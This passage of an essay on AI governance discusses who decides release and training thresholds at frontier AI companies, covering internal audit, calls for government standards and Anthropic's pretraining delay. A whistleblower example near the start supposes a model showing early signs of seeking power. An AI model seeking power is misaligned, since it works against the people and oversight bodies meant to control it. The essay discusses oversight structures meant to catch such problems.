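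Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who report to the board rather than to the research lead. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer would not have to disclose sensitive information to outsiders.

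Schuett raises most of the following objections. Audits delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods and might have added weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so a company might hire auditors whom the head of research can easily confuse.

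Schuett replies that these are reasons to set up internal audit carefully, for instance by training auditors in AI and also using outside reviewers. That is fair, but the evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, and much of it shows only that companies with good auditors also tend to have better controls. Still, even a mediocre auditor would probably notice that the company had never defined its most important threshold.

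Schuett does not want to rely on companies to do this voluntarily, and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and may require them to have an internal audit function.

### Should the government set the standard?

In September 2026, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to US Senate leaders. They asked for a law that would let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted independent audits to be compulsory and states to remain free to pass stronger laws. Five individuals also signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the New York assemblyman Alex Bores.

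The letter did not ask for any particular committee or officer inside the company. If the government set a good enough standard, the company's internal structure would matter less. Suppose the standard required a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its model raised a novice's chance of success by no more than ten percentage points. The 40-person trial would not show this. The head of research would have to run a larger trial or add whatever safeguards the standard accepted, no matter who had the final say.

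The coalition mainly argues that companies have shown they cannot be trusted to set their own rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race. Even a sincere chief executive in that position has a lot to gain from deciding what counts as safe.

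Officials may not know the right number either. Setting the limit too low could delay a useful model for months over a danger that does not exist, while setting it too high could let companies point to a government standard as they release dangerous models. Others worry about bureaucracy. The investor David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

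An internal mandate would still be useful under a government standard, because somebody in the company has to design the trial, notice that a volunteer cheated and decide whether to believe a surprising result. The drug rules combine a required specification with a quality unit that applies it, and Intas showed that a specification does little good when the people running the tests are dishonest. The coalition's proposal and a quality unit would therefore work better together than either alone.

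### Fixing the structure in a fast-changing field

A legislature might also write the wrong structure into law. Williams and Freund warn that the industry should not settle too early on one approach to its safety frameworks. Freund (formerly Schuett) also wants developers to adopt standard methods of risk management. The two positions are compatible if the law fixes some requirements and lets others change.

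The test for biological risk should probably change often, and a statute that specified a 320-person trial could be out of date before the trial began. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days. The safety lead's larger trial could take most of that time, and by the end the company might have a new model to test.

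Decision rights tend to last longer, as the FDA's rule on quality units has. The same paper compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, including who can approve or override a decision. It predicts that findings about models will go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest, because companies change their governance less often.

AI companies reorganise, so a law that named a "head of biological testing" might soon refer to a job that no longer existed. The FDA avoided this problem by letting companies choose the quality unit's name. Schuett mentions another solution from other industries, where the law often requires internal audit in broad terms and regulators fill in the details, which are easier to revise.

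A company could also adopt a structure before any law required it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise not to deploy models above a certain level of ability without the board's approval. The promise would place little burden on the company and would let others see how it worked. In this dispute, the directors would have to choose between the head of research and the safety lead, and they might well defer to the chief executive. But they would at least hear that the company's two experts disagreed.

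### Anthropic's delay

The most recent public decision of this kind concerned training, not release. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

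The delay suggests that a developer can be cautious without a mandate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

It is less clear who made the decision. The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), begins "We recently decided" and does not identify the people involved. They may have included the board, the officer who oversees the company's safety policy, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the directors. A safety lead may have insisted on the delay, or may have asked for six months and been overruled.

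Anthropic's policy did not clearly require a pause either. In February the company had dropped its commitment to pause, and in April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom let Anthropic act before anything went wrong, but would also have let it start training on schedule. After earlier slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

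Outsiders also have trouble verifying the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the pause were fake. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are supposed to have employee-like access, and they might be able to tell whether a large training run was under way.

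Most of the six designs would not have changed who made this decision. A quality unit that approves releases would have had no say over pretraining. The EU code, which Anthropic signed, applies to development but lets the company choose who decides. Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November, so Sarbanes-Oxley determines who hires its financial auditor, but not who decides when to train the next model.

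Amodei would like the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. His essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. None of the five is about which executive or committee should decide. The essay also calls for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and that liability is not enough without regulation.

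Anthropic is also trying out a small restriction on internal use, a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggests that the law might require 60 to 90 days. In the example, 14 days would let the safety lead raise a concern before the company used the model for research, but would be far too short for a 320-person trial.

Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This fits the view of former OpenAI director Helen Toner, who argued about OpenAI's August pause that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of waiting for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This makes sense, because six weeks is useful only if the security work is finished by then. But somebody has to judge whether the company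 has met the standard. If Anthropic's head of research and its safety lead disagree about that in January, no law determines who should prevail.
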